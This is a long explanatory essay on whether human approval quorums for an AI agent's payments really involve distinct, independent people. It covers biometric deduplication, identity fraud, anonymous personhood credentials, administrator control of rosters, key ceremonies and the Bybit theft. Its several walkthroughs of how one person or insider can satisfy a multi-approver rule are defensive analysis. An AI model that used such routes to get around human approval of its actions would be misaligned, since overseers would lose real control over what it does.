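For this reason, NIST sets different limits for the two uses of biometrics. When software compares a face with one passport, it may wrongly match at most 1 in 10,000 impostors. When it searches a whole database, at most 1 search in 1,000 may pick out the wrong person. The second limit is much stricter than it looks because the chance of a false alarm in one search is roughly the number of people enrolled times the false match rate of a single comparison. With a million people enrolled, that rate has to be about one in a billion. A human must also review any match before the service turns an applicant away.

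A quorum is in more danger from misses, where the software fails to recognise someone who has already enrolled, than from false matches, which inconvenience honest people. NIST explains in its material on iris recognition that a system can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

NIST measures this trade-off by running developers' iris software on images that the developers never see. Results for one program, which NIST updated on 14 May 2026, come from a database of 500,000 people:

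| False alarms allowed | Enrolled people missed, both eyes | Enrolled people missed, one eye |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 searches | 0.51% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 searches | 0.61% | 11.3% |

With both eyes and the stricter setting, the program would miss about one duplicate in 164. With one eye, it would miss about one in nine. Other programs may do better. But in 2018 the most accurate program NIST tested already missed about one in 150, with 160,000 people enrolled and the same limit on false alarms. The main difference therefore seems to be a larger database rather than a lower miss rate.

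A miss rate of 0.61% would be good for distributing aid, since a few people collecting twice would do little harm. It is also a fairly good deterrent, because a fraudster who tries to enrol twice will nearly always fail. But it isn't a guarantee, and these tests presumably include few people trying to avoid recognition. NIST tells staff who collect biometrics on site to look for glue, putty and other foreign materials.

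The company doesn't need any of this for three officers. It can compare their faces by eye and avoid storing biometric data, which the guidelines allow only with informed consent and a published deletion policy.

### When the evidence is false

Fraudsters have often passed employers' checks when applying for remote jobs. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The workers used identities stolen from 68 Americans, according to the US Justice Department. Chapman kept the employers' laptops in her home, so the workers seemed to be logging in from the United States.

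A stolen identity can pass background checks because the records belong to a real person with a job history and no convictions. KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker who passed its checks this way. The applicant also got through four video interviews, and the photograph on file had been altered with AI.

These workers wanted salaries and access, and the cases don't show anyone using two identities to approve the same payment. But someone who can get one remote job under a stolen name can probably get two. If the company created approver identifiers automatically from its personnel records, that worker could fill two places on a roster, each with a plausible employment history.

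An attacker can also fabricate evidence of a person who doesn't exist, perhaps by opening a credit card under a false name to build up a credit record. NIST calls this synthetic identity fraud. The guidelines require services to check details against official records and, after a successful check, to send a notice to the applicant's confirmed address. The notice gives the victim of a stolen identity a chance to object, but an invented identity has no such victim, so catching it depends more on the check against official records.

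Online checks can also fail because the camera may not be filming the applicant. An attacker can hold a mask or a screen in front of it, or bypass it by feeding generated video directly into the software. For remote biometric checks, NIST requires software that accepts fewer than 7% of test attempts to fool the sensor. If each attempt succeeded 7% of the time and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once.

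The company needs separate defences against false video feeds, such as confirming that the images come from a known camera. The guidelines don't treat AI as a separate threat, on the grounds that it makes existing attacks easier to carry out or more convincing and that the same controls apply. This is reasonable for forged documents, which the company can check against the issuer's records however good they look. It is less reassuring for video calls, where the control is often a person judging whether a face looks real.

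### In person, by wallet or from company records

An in-person check removes the camera problem, and it is the only method here that can directly establish that two approvers are different people. The three officers could meet in one room, show their passports, and each unlock and enrol a new token while the others watch. No single person could appear as all three officers at once, so the meeting provides the kind of task that Douceur's argument requires. It would show that the officers are three different people even if every passport were forged.

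This works only if the officers all attend the same meeting. If they visit separately over a week, the result again depends on documents and on whether the same employee is at the desk each time. The treasurer could also send an accomplice who poses as the controller, enrols a token and hands it over afterwards. The accomplice would have to fool everyone who knows the real controller, which is hard in a small company and easier in one whose staff have only met on video.

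A government digital wallet is an app that holds official identity details with the government's digital signature, which makes a forged scan useless. In *AI Identity*, a report from AIFT in Singapore, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) criticise the European Union's wallet scheme as a basis for AI identity because it serves citizens rather than agents. This is an advantage for enrolling human approvers, since an agent can't apply for its own wallet.

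However, a wallet may show only who owns the phone. Under NIST's IAL2, a service can accept the wallet's credential once someone unlocks it and presents the signed details, without looking at the person. The treasurer could therefore use the controller's phone and PIN to pass as the controller. IAL3 addresses this by requiring a comparison with the applicant's face.

Company records are most useful for finding duplicates. One person drawing two salaries leaves traces in tax numbers, bank accounts and emergency contacts. But the records are based on what the company accepted at hiring, so they add little for a recent remote hire. Testimony from colleagues who have worked with both approvers for years is better evidence than any document.

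| Method | Good evidence that | How one person could still appear as two |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting with all approvers | The people present are different | A stand-in enrols and hands over the token |
| Separate on-site checks | Each applicant matches a document | A forged document passes validation, and nobody compares the faces |
| Digital wallet | A government issued these details | Someone borrows an unlocked phone, or holds wallets from two countries |
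| Employer records | The company has known this person for years | A remote worker was hired under two names |

For the invented company, one meeting combined with its existing records is probably stronger than any online service, and cheaper.

### Counting people without naming them

Sometimes an organisation wants to know that two people approved an action without recording which two. Suppose it has 200 trained reviewers, any two of whom may authorise an agent's most dangerous actions. Criminals who can see who approves these actions know whom to bribe or threaten. Anonymous approval would make it harder for them to choose a target.

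*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that could show that approvers are different people. Several of the paper's lead authors worked for OpenAI or Microsoft at the time. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, which shows that its holder is a real person and discloses nothing else. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and the services can't link those pseudonyms even if they cooperate with each other and the issuer.

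The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. At least one step of enrolment therefore has to happen offline, such as a visit to an office or a check of a physical document. An issuer doesn't have to use biometrics. A state could offer one credential to everyone with a tax number, and a company could issue its own.

EthSystems' *Resilient Plural Identity* describes one way to build such a credential. It is an undated account of a working prototype by a team that was then part of the Ethereum Foundation. Adapted to the company, the design would work as follows.

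At enrolment, an officer's phone creates a random secret s and computes

C = H(s, a),

where H is a hash function and a contains facts about the holder, such as a role. The issuer checks the officer's identity and adds C to a list. C reveals neither s nor a.

The issuer then hashes the list in pairs until one short value remains, called the root. For three officers,

R = H(H(C₁, C₂), H(C₃, 0)).

The controller can show that C₂ is on the list by supplying C₁ and H(C₃, 0), from which anyone can recompute R. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Even for a list of a million people, recomputing R takes only about 20 hashing steps.

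To approve a payment, the phone receives a context x from the payment system and computes

v = H(s, x).

The phone sends v with a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. This proof shows that the phone knows a secret s, that the matching C is on the list with root R, and that v comes from the same s and the context x. The payment system doesn't learn s or which C matches it.

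The value v is usually called a nullifier. The same secret and context always produce the same nullifier, so a second approval from the same credential is visible as a repeat. Take the 2.4 million dollar transfer, with its 2-of-3 rule and some invented values:

| What arrives | Secret used | Nullifier | Approvals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof from the treasurer | s₁ | 7c41 | 1 |
| A new proof from the treasurer | s₁ | 7c41 | 1 |
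| A proof from the controller | s₂ | e09a | 2 |

The payment system receives two different nullifiers and releases the money. The nullifiers show that two of the three credentials were used to approve the payment, but not which two. The next payment has a different context, so the treasurer's nullifier changes from 7c41 to, say, b35d. Nobody can link the two values without the secret.

In EthSystems' prototype, the context x identifies the application, and the software rejects any nullifier it has seen before. This suits a vote, but it would let the treasurer approve only one payment ever. If x were different for every proof, the treasurer's two proofs would have different nullifiers and count as two people. The payment system should therefore compute x itself from the action hash and the random number for this attempt, and require the same x in every proof for the attempt.

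The proof also shows only that some software had the secret s. It gives no evidence that a person unlocked a device, so an agent that can read s from the phone's storage can approve. A passkey would provide that evidence, but its public key would identify the officer unless the zero-knowledge proof also covered the passkey signature.

### What nullifiers miss

A nullifier only reveals that one secret was used twice, so it doesn't show whether one person has two secrets. If the treasurer gets onto the list as both C₁ and C₂, the payment system receives two different nullifiers and counts two approvals, as it would with two ordinary keys. The scheme therefore depends on the issuer giving each person only one credential, which requires the identity checks described above.

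Adler and colleagues claim that malicious actors would find it difficult to obtain many credentials. This is enough for their main purpose, because a fraudster with two accounts on a forum does far less damage than one with ten thousand. But a fraudster needs only one extra credential to meet a 2-of-3 quorum alone.

EthSystems try to enforce the limit with cryptography. An applicant proves ownership of an existing identity, such as a passport. A group of independent operators, each with a share of a secret key, then turns the passport data into a tag without seeing the data. The same passport always gives the same tag, so the system refuses a second enrolment. An ordinary hash wouldn't hide the passport number, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match.

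This gives one entry for each source document, as the team acknowledges in its table of safeguards, although it also describes the result as one entry for each real-world identity. A dual national with two passports can therefore have two entries. The prototype also accepts email accounts, and most people can create as many of those as they like.

Holders can also sell or lend a credential. The secret is only a number, so the buyer may need only a copy of it. Limiting each person to one credential helps a little, because each seller can supply only one. In EthSystems' prototype, holders also can't get a replacement, which might make them reluctant to part with theirs. But someone who buys credentials from two reviewers can still satisfy the rule alone, just as someone who rents two officers' keys can.

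Anonymity makes selling safer. If a named controller's key is used to approve a theft, the police know whom to investigate, but a seller among 200 anonymous reviewers can hope never to be identified.

This loss of accountability may matter more than anything the company gains. NIST gives accountability for high-risk actions, such as changing how much water a dam releases, as one reason to link an online user to a real person. An organisation with anonymous approvers can't retrain someone who approves everything, or notice that the same two people always act together. It also needs a way to remove a single stolen credential, which the prototype doesn't have.

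After a fraud, the company could recover some accountability by asking each officer to recompute the nullifier for that payment and prove that it comes from their own entry on the list. An honest officer could then show that their nullifier wasn't one of the two recorded. But a criminal who threatens the officers can demand the same proof. EthSystems also acknowledge that anyone who obtains a holder's secret can work out all of the holder's past nullifiers. With only three officers, anonymity is weak anyway, since a note that the chief financial officer was on a plane may be enough to identify the other two as the approvers.

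### One issuer or several?

If a single issuer controls who counts as a person, it can exclude people, make mistakes that nobody corrects, or shut down. Adler and colleagues therefore favour several issuers, so that no central body has all the power and people can choose whether to rely on a government document, a biometric scan or the word of people who know them. Each person could still hold only a limited number of credentials in total.

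EthSystems also consider an issuer that turns hostile and revokes everyone's credentials or creates new ones for people who don't exist. In their design, enrolled holders don't need the issuer again because the list is on a public blockchain. Newcomers can enrol through a different source. Without this design, a company whose officers relied on one outside issuer couldn't pay anybody if that issuer went bankrupt.

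For a quorum, however, a limit greater than one is a serious problem. If there are m issuers and the payment system accepts credentials from any of them, one person can legitimately make m approvals. To guarantee at least h people, the rule needs

k ≥ (h − 1)m + 1.

With one issuer, two approvals guarantee two people. With two issuers it takes three approvals, and with five it takes six, because one person can hold a credential from each issuer even if no issuer makes a mistake.

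Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has defended a looser limit. According to EthSystems' summary of his 2025 essay on digital identity, the cost of holding N identities should rise with N². People with a good reason for a second pseudonym could then have one, while a mass attack would be too expensive. If one identity cost 50 dollars' worth of time and fees, two would cost 200 dollars and a thousand would cost 50 million. This is a sensible way to protect an online vote, but it would not protect the transfer, because a thief would pay 200 dollars to steal 2.4 million.

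The prototype's deposit has the same weakness. Each entry requires a refundable 0.1 ether, so the cost rises in proportion to N, not N², although EthSystems present it as matching Buterin's idea. They also plan to require three vouches for each newcomer and limit each member to giving two in their lifetime. If T fake members try to add n more, they need 3n vouches and have at most 2(T + n), so n can't exceed 2T. This improves on unlimited vouching, but an attacker who already has two fake members doesn't need a third.

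The company could use several issuers more safely by requiring a credential from each of them for every approval. Each approval would then come with one nullifier per issuer, and all of them would have to be new. As long as one issuer really does limit people to one credential, nobody can approve twice without someone else's credential. With two issuers, A and B, the choices compare as follows:

| Accepted credentials | Can one person approve twice if both issuers work correctly? | Can one person approve twice if A issues duplicates? | Can a new officer enrol if A closes? |
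|---|---|---|---|
| A only | No | Yes | No |
| Either A or B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both A and B | No | No | No |

Accepting either issuer keeps the company working but makes the count of distinct people less reliable than requiring both would. Requiring both gives a new officer twice as many ways to get stuck.

The case for using one issuer is that its limit applies to the quorum without a formula. World ID comes closest to attempting this for everyone. It enrols people by scanning their irises with its Orb device. EthSystems call it the strongest guarantee of one identity per person now available, although they cite no error rates for it. Critics object to a private company collecting such data worldwide. In March 2024, Spain's data-protection authority ordered the project to stop scanning people there.

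Personhood credentials could also help against agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve, a form of deception that concerns Adler and colleagues. For example, a service might ask an agent to prove that it acts for a real person. That would stop one person from sending a thousand agents to claim a thousand free trials. Like a mandate, this proof would not count as approval of a particular payment.

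A company with three known officers can avoid most of these problems by acting as its own issuer. It can meet the officers in person, confirm that they are three different people, and create a credential for each, or an ordinary directory entry if it doesn't need anonymity. The remaining risk is that an administrator later adds a fourth entry.

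## Who decides which identities count?

Suppose the three officers met, showed their passports and enrolled new tokens in front of one another. A month later, an IT administrator records the treasurer's and the controller's tokens as lost and registers two phones as replacements. Both phones belong to the administrator. When the agent proposes the 2.4 million dollar transfer, the administrator unlocks each phone and approves it, and the payment system receives two valid approvals from two identifiers on the roster. The policy still requires two of three officers, but the effective quorum size is one, because the administrator, who isn't an officer, can satisfy the rule alone.

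### What an administrator can change

The payment system compares approvals with records that other people maintain. Someone who can change those records alone can usually satisfy the rule alone:

| What the administrator controls | What they could do | What the payment system would see |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Invent two employees and enrol a phone for each | Two new approvers |
| Account recovery | Replace two officers' "lost" tokens | The usual identifiers with newer keys |
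| Roster | Put two accomplices in the officers' places | A new policy with different names |
| Policy | Lower `required` to 1, or apply the rule only above 5 million dollars | A rule that one approval satisfies, or no rule for this payment |
| Single sign-on | Log in as the treasurer, then as the controller | Two ordinary logins |

Under Schrock's policy format, someone who invents employees must also get their identifiers onto the roster. If the company automatically adds everyone whose job title is "finance officer" to the roster, inventing employees with that title is enough.

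Account recovery is probably the most dangerous power in the table because it looks ordinary. People do lose phones, and replacing one changes neither the identifiers nor the policy, so the policy hash stays the same.

Single sign-on lets employees log in once through an identity provider, a service that then confirms their identity to the company's other applications. If the approval application counts account names, as in the workflow AWS describes, an administrator who can log in as anyone can approve twice without using a key. Passkeys make this harder, unless anyone logged in as the controller can register a new one.

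An administrator may be able to bypass approvals. In *The EMILIA Protocol*, an individual Internet-Draft on the wider architecture, Schrock (2026) acknowledges that valid evidence can't stop an administrator who has another way to make the payment, such as the company's own login at the bank.

### Who signs the approver directory

Each entry in Schrock's approver directory is a leaf of a Merkle tree with a signed root. An approval can include the few hashes that link the officer's entry to that root, so the payment system can check the officer's key without contacting the directory. When an officer changes phones, the company adds a new entry and ends the validity of the old one.

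The signer matters because many companies will pay an outside firm, the operator, to run the approval service. The operator can't forge the treasurer's signature without the treasurer's key. But an operator that also controlled the directory could enrol its own key under the treasurer's name, which Schrock describes as "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it".

Schrock therefore requires the company to sign the root with a key it controls, preferably in secure hardware. If the operator runs the directory, every new entry needs a second signature, from a company administrator's key or from a quorum of already enrolled approvers. The evidence for each approval must include that second signature.

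If only the operator signed the root, the verifier must treat the approvals as the operator's word that the officers agreed, the same standing as class C, even if each officer signed with a secure phone. According to Revision 11 of the draft, from August 2026, the reference software doesn't yet apply this rule and no published test covers it. A company that relies on that software could trust an operator-signed directory more than the draft allows.

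These rules protect the company much better from the operator than from its own staff. One administrator's key can supply the second signature, and the draft doesn't specify how many people must control the key that signs the root. If the administrator with the two phones also controls the root key, the fraudulent entries will satisfy every rule in the draft.

Counter-sign has an enrolment registry for the same purpose. An organisation root key, separate from the coordinating service's key, must sign every link between a person and a key. Kumaresan requires this whoever runs the registry, which makes the rule simpler:

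| | Schrock's directory | Kumaresan's registry |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | A Merkle tree with a signed root | A chain in which each entry includes a hash of the one before |
| Company's signature | On the root, plus a second signature on each entry if the operator runs the directory | On every entry |
| If only the service signs | The approvals count as the service's word | The entry breaks the protocol's rules |
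| People needed to use the company's key | Not specified | Not specified |

The company could fill the gap in the last row by splitting its root key, for example with FROST, so that no single employee can sign a directory entry.

### What a log can detect

Both designs keep old entries, which makes a fraud harder to hide. Suppose the administrator registers the two phones on Monday, approves the transfer on Tuesday and wants to remove the evidence on Friday. In a hash chain, changing Monday's entries changes every later hash. An auditor who kept Tuesday's final hash will see that it no longer matches the chain.

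Anyone can rewrite a chain of plain hashes by recomputing it from the beginning, and an auditor who kept no earlier hash won't notice. Kumaresan acknowledges that counter-sign's log of approvals is only as trustworthy as the earlier hash the auditor has kept. The enrolment registry is also a hash chain, so the same limit presumably applies there.

Publishing the log lets the real controller see that "controller-01" has a new phone. The controller is the best person to catch this, since a stranger can't tell a fraudulent replacement from a genuine one. But if the administrator registers the phones at 9:00 and approves the transfer at 9:05, an alert that the controller reads at 9:30 comes too late. The company could prevent this by alerting all three officers at once and not counting a new key for 48 hours, though neither draft requires a waiting period. An officer who replaced a broken phone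 would also have to wait 48 hours before their approvals counted.

A dishonest log operator can also show different people different versions of the log. The payment system might receive a directory with the administrator's phones in it, while the officers see one without them. Schrock recommends outside witnesses who sign each version after confirming that it extends the last one they saw. The witnesses must have separate administrators and separate keys, so several programs run by one operator don't qualify. If two people compare their signed versions and find a conflict, they have proof that something is wrong, but versions that agree may both be out of date.

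If the company dismisses the controller, a payment system that still uses last month's directory will keep accepting the controller's key. Schrock's architecture draft states more generally that having no record of a revocation doesn't show that a key is still valid. The payment system needs a recent signed root and should refuse an older one, even if its signature is genuine.

### A quorum for changing the quorum

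Let k be the number of people needed to approve a payment when all the records are honest. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the smallest number of people who can take over the quorum through each record, such as the directory, the recovery process or the policy. Anyone trying to steal the money can choose the easiest route, so

effective quorum size ≤ min(k, c₁, c₂, …).

Suppose the invented company needs two people to approve a payment and two to change the policy, but one administrator can replace lost tokens. The minimum number of people needed to get a payment approved is then one, because the administrator could replace two approvers' tokens and use them. Requiring three of three approvals wouldn't help, because the administrator could replace all three tokens.

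To keep the effective size at k, the company has to make every c at least k, so that changing the quorum takes at least as many independent people as using it. Independence matters here as much as it does for payments. If two administrators must agree to each enrolment but one can reset the other's password, c is one.

The formula gives only an upper limit, because people can combine their powers. Suppose each help-desk employee can reset one account. Under the 2-of-3 rule, an employee who isn't an officer can supply only one approval, but an officer who also works on the help desk can supply both required approvals by resetting another officer's account. Approvers should therefore have no power, however small, over other approvers' accounts.

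There is a good reason to require more people to approve a roster change than a payment. Criminals who coerce two officers for an hour can get one fraudulent transfer approved. If two officers can also change the roster, the criminals can make them enrol two new keys, then use those keys to approve transfers until someone notices. A higher threshold for roster changes, like the one in Ellison's example, would prevent this but increase the risk of a lockout.

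The rule also has to govern changes to itself. Otherwise an administrator could lower the number of people needed to change the roster, then change the roster without anyone else's approval.

### The first enrolment

None of this works on the first day, when there is nobody yet to approve an enrolment. Someone has to create the first key and persuade others to accept it. The internet's domain name system has the same problem on a much larger scale.

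The Domain Name System (DNS) converts names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Digital signatures protect the answers from tampering, and the chain of signatures ends at one key, the root key signing key (KSK). The KSK signs a second key, which signs the data in the root zone, the top level of the system. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, controls the KSK and uses it at public ceremonies.

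*Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root zone, records the ceremony of 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California. The participants signed the second key for the last quarter of 2026 and destroyed two old hardware security modules, the devices that hold the KSK. The previous two ceremonies were on 30 April at the other site, in Culpeper, Virginia, and on 11 February in El Segundo.

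The steps of a key signing ceremony resemble an approval quorum. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the company Verisign sends a request with the exact public keys to be signed a month or two beforehand. ICANN staff, Verisign staff, external auditors and independent security experts called Trusted Community Representatives then attend the ceremony. When ICANN began the ceremonies in 2010, it assigned seven of these representatives to each site and required at least three to activate the equipment. Representatives are also replaced at a ceremony, so the same witnesses are present for a change to the roster as for a use of the key.

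ICANN broadcasts the ceremony live and publishes the audit footage. The procedure is so strict that small deviations are normal. LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, written by someone who had served as a representative for two years, describes one ceremony as the first in that time with no exceptions to the script.

People still have to trust ICANN, which chooses the representatives, but the ceremonies make it harder for ICANN to misuse the key secretly, because outsiders have to take part and thousands of strangers can watch. The regress ends with an event that many people saw and a public key that many of them copied, rather than with a proof.

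ICANN has just replaced the KSK, which shows how one trust root can replace another. ICANN had to retire a replacement key generated in 2023 because the modules holding it were no longer supported. It bought modules from another vendor and generated a new key in 2024. The outgoing key then signed a set of keys that included the new one. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, a resolver (a computer that looks up addresses for users) can add the new key to its trusted list after seeing it correctly signed for 30 days. The wait gives ICANN time to notice if someone who has stolen the outgoing key tries to introduce a false replacement.

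The new key took over on 11 October 2026, 21 months after ICANN first published it in the root zone. According to a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS (*ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表*, 2026), ICANN has said that the change went as planned and that it is assessing reports of some affected systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

The hypothetical company can copy the important parts without building a vault. The three officers, an administrator and an outside auditor could create the directory key together in one room. The auditor and the bank would each keep a copy of the public key and the first signed root. If an administrator later replaced the whole directory, it would no longer match those copies, and the administrator would have to explain why.

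### When several authorities vouch for a key

A company might ask two authorities to vouch for each approver so that it doesn't depend on only one. This helps only if the two don't rely on the same person.

In 1997, Michael Reiter and Stuart Stubblebine proposed checking who owns a key by requiring several independent certification paths. A certification path is a chain of signed statements that leads from a key the verifier already trusts, through intermediaries who each vouch for the next key, to the key in question. Two paths are independent if they have no intermediary in common. If a verifier requires p independent paths to agree on who owns a key, it takes at least p dishonest intermediaries to make it accept a false answer, because each one can corrupt only one path. Reiter and Stubblebine also limited the length of the paths, since a long chain gives more people a chance to lie or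 make a mistake. With that limit, finding the largest set of independent paths becomes very slow for big networks, so they used approximations.

Suppose the company requires three of five approvers, and accepts a key only if its directory office and its bank both vouch for it. Both of them get their information from one HR manager:

```
                / directory office \
payment system                       HR manager -- Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Eli
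                \ bank             /
```

Both paths to each approver go through the HR manager, so they count as only one independent path. The HR manager can attach new keys to three of the names, and both authorities will pass them on in good faith, so the effective quorum size is one.

Now suppose that a bank clerk starts meeting approvers and checking their keys directly. For anyone the clerk has checked, the payment system requires both the clerk's and the HR manager's statements. It still accepts the rest on the HR manager's word:

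| Approvers the clerk has checked | Effective size of the 3-of-5 rule | Who could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | The HR manager |
| 3 | 2 | The HR manager and one checked approver, or the HR manager and the clerk |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | The HR manager and the clerk |

Checking only one or two approvers doesn't help, because the HR manager still controls at least three names. Even after the clerk checks all five, two people can satisfy a rule meant to need three. A third independent check on any three of the keys would raise the number of people needed to three, because the HR manager and the clerk would then control only two names between them.

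In 1998, Raph Levien and Alex Aiken studied how many keys an attacker has to compromise before a method for judging certificates accepts forged keys. They analysed methods that treat trust as a flow through the network, in which each intermediary can pass on only a limited amount. If the HR manager can pass on only one unit of trust, a hundred invented approvers would together count as one. But the five honest approvers in the first diagram would also count as one, so the company couldn't pay anyone.

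An attacker who controls enough certifiers can defeat any of these methods. If genuine keys normally come with two certificates, an attacker who controls two certifiers can give a forged key the same support. The methods also cover only the keys, not the identity checks behind them. If the bank clerk and the HR manager both use the same outside company to check passports, the diagram will show two independent paths where there is really one.

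### One person in two organisations

Adding authorities also creates the opposite problem. Suppose a payment needs one approval from the company and one from its joint-venture partner. Priya Rao works part-time for both, as "rao-finance" at one and "p.rao-04" at the other. If she approves from both accounts, the payment system counts two approvers, even though both organisations correctly checked her passport and the two certification paths are completely independent.

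The organisations could look for such overlaps in several ways:

- **Comparing identity numbers.** This is cheap, but each organisation has to disclose its approvers' details to the other, and it misses someone who used two different documents.
- **Comparing secret tags.** The organisations could turn each number into a tag that neither can compute alone, as EthSystems do with passports. This protects the data but misses the same people.
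- **Meeting together.** All the approvers attend one session, which is awkward for organisations on different continents.
- **Asking.** Each approver declares any other approver identifiers they hold. This would catch Priya, who has nothing to hide, but not a fraudster.

The payment system can also avoid the problem by counting each organisation's approvals separately. If each organisation gives each person only one identifier, *a* approvals from one organisation and *b* from the other must come from at least max(*a*, *b*) people. Two approvals from the same organisation therefore guarantee two people, but one from each could both come from the same person. A joint venture that wants both organisations involved and at least two people could require two approvals from one organisation and one from the other.

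### Roots with legal backing

A company could also rely on a legally supervised authority. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), an August preprint from the Italian firm Hyperlabs, describes a system that checks every action an agent attempts against a mandate that a principal has signed. A principal is a person, organisation or organisational role with a verifiable identity, such as a certificate under the EU's eIDAS regulation, an organisational seal or a credential in an EU digital wallet. The system is still being built, and support for the stronger, legally qualified signatures is planned.

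For each type of action, the mandate specifies whether the agent may act alone, must wait for a human to confirm, or may not act. An agent can't remove the confirmation requirement by delegating part of its mandate to another agent, but the principal can remove it by signing a new mandate. The paper describes no quorum for signing the mandate or confirming an action, so c, as defined above, is one for anyone who can sign as the principal. Racioppi also acknowledges that it is not settled law whether a signed mandate counts as a legal act of delegation.

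Under the eIDAS regulation, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Only a natural person can make one, while an organisation uses a seal. A seal on an approval therefore shows which organisation approved it but not which employee, so it shouldn't count as a person.

A supervised provider must verify an applicant's identity before issuing the certificate behind a qualified signature. The signing key must be in a certified device, which the provider may manage for the signer. The regulation also requires that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, keep the key under their sole control. A valid qualified signature is therefore good evidence that a particular person, whose identity the provider checked, signed exactly these data. It doesn't show that this person is the company's controller or has authority over its money.

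Qualified certificates would have made the fraud with the two phones harder, since an IT administrator can't issue one in the controller's name. The administrator would have to deceive the certificate provider or change the record that matches certificates to places on the roster, which is still possible if one person can edit that record alone.

The regulation doesn't prevent the treasurer from getting a certificate from each of two providers, and a certificate may give a pseudonym, marked as such, instead of a name. Two valid qualified signatures can therefore come from one person. The company should refuse pseudonyms for approvers and compare the names on the certificates. Many certificates also include a national identity or tax number, which makes duplicates easier to find, but someone with numbers from two countries could still appear twice.

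## Do different people give independent approvals?

Suppose the company has solved the identity problem. The treasurer and the controller are different people, each holds one key, and no administrator can change the directory alone. The agent reads a forged invoice and tells both officers that the new account is the supplier's. Neither officer checks further, both approve the $2.4 million transfer, and the money goes to a thief.

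Two approvers' mistakes are independent if knowing that one was wrong doesn't make it more likely that the other was. These officers' mistakes were not independent, because the description that misled the treasurer was very likely to mislead the controller too. Counting the distinct approvers correctly would not have revealed that their mistakes were linked.

### Why approvers fail together

Officers acting in good faith can share a source of error. They may read the same misleading summary from the agent or rely on the same faulty display. Each may also check less because the other is there. For example, the treasurer might assume the controller will compare the account numbers, while the controller assumes the treasurer already has.

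An approval may also reflect someone else's judgement instead of the approver's. In many companies, the treasurer and the controller both report to the chief financial officer. If the chief financial officer tells them that a payment must go out today, their two approvals may reflect only the decision of the chief financial officer, who isn't one of the approvers.

The two officers could also plan a theft together, or criminals could threaten them both. A quorum prevents neither, but Schrock argues that signed approvals under each person's name make both traceable. Traceability probably deters colluders more than it helps victims of threats, who would sign anyway. A short approval window gives victims some protection, because criminals have to control both officers at about the same time, but it also leaves an honest officer less time to phone the supplier.

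### A model of shared mistakes

Let p be the probability that one approver wrongly approves a bad request, and suppose that all k approvers must approve. With probability c, the approvers share whatever leads them right or wrong, so they all err together at rate p. Otherwise each errs alone. The probability that a bad request gets through is

c·p + (1 − c)·pᵏ.

Here are the results for p = 0.1 and two values of c:

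| Approvers who must all approve | c = 0.2 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.0145 |
| 3 | 0.0208 | 0.00595 |
| 5 | 0.02001 | 0.00501 |

With c = 0.2, the second approver removes most of the risk and the third removes much less. Adding more approvers cannot bring the probability below c·p, which is 0.02. Two approvers with c = 0.05 give a lower probability than any number with c = 0.2, so the company may reduce the risk more by making its two officers less alike than by adding a third.

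In this model, c is also the correlation between any two approvers' errors. If the treasurer has wrongly approved a payment, the chance that the controller will do the same is c + (1 − c)p, or 0.28, instead of 0.1.

In the model, p stays the same however many people take part, but if officers relax because someone else is also checking, p goes up. With c = 0.2, two officers who each miss 25% of bad requests let through 10% of them, the same share as one officer who misses 10%.

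The numbers also describe accidents better than attacks, because an attacker looks for a cause of error that the approvers share. If the attacker controls the screen that both officers read, c and p may both be close to 1 for that request, even if the officers rarely make mistakes otherwise.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than 400,000 ether and related tokens from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. In a statement dated the same day, Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than $1.5 billion. The theft happened during a scheduled transfer from a cold wallet, which holds reserves, to a hot wallet for everyday use.

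The cold wallet was an account from Safe, which now recommends such accounts for AI agents. According to Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack*, three of six signers had to approve each transaction, and Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025) reported that Zhou wrote on the day of the theft that all the signers had seen an interface with the correct address.

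The interface the signers saw was false. In an update six days later, Bybit (2025) announced that attackers had compromised a Safe developer's credentials, entered Safe's infrastructure and deceived the signers. Bybit had hired the investigators who found no break-in at Bybit itself, but it noted that Safe had confirmed the compromise on Safe's side.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the attackers added code to Safe's web page that behaved normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When one of those signers approved the transfer, the code sent a different transaction to the signing device and then restored the original details in the record, so the next signer probably saw an ordinary transfer too. The substituted transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe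 Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that the code disappeared from Safe's storage two minutes after the attack.

All three signatures were valid and covered the same transaction. If all six signers had been required to approve, three more people would have seen the same false page.

Signers confirm transactions on hardware wallets, which can have their own screens. But Rivas and colleagues found that even a device that lists the parts of such a transaction shows the important part as code. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) describes the two transactions as nearly impossible for most users to tell apart in that form. Zhou admitted that he "didn't check fully" on his device, according to Cyfrin. He might have missed the fraud even if he had, because Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type in January.

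An independent display would have helped if it had used software that the attackers couldn't change and had translated the transaction into something like "this replaces the program that controls the wallet".

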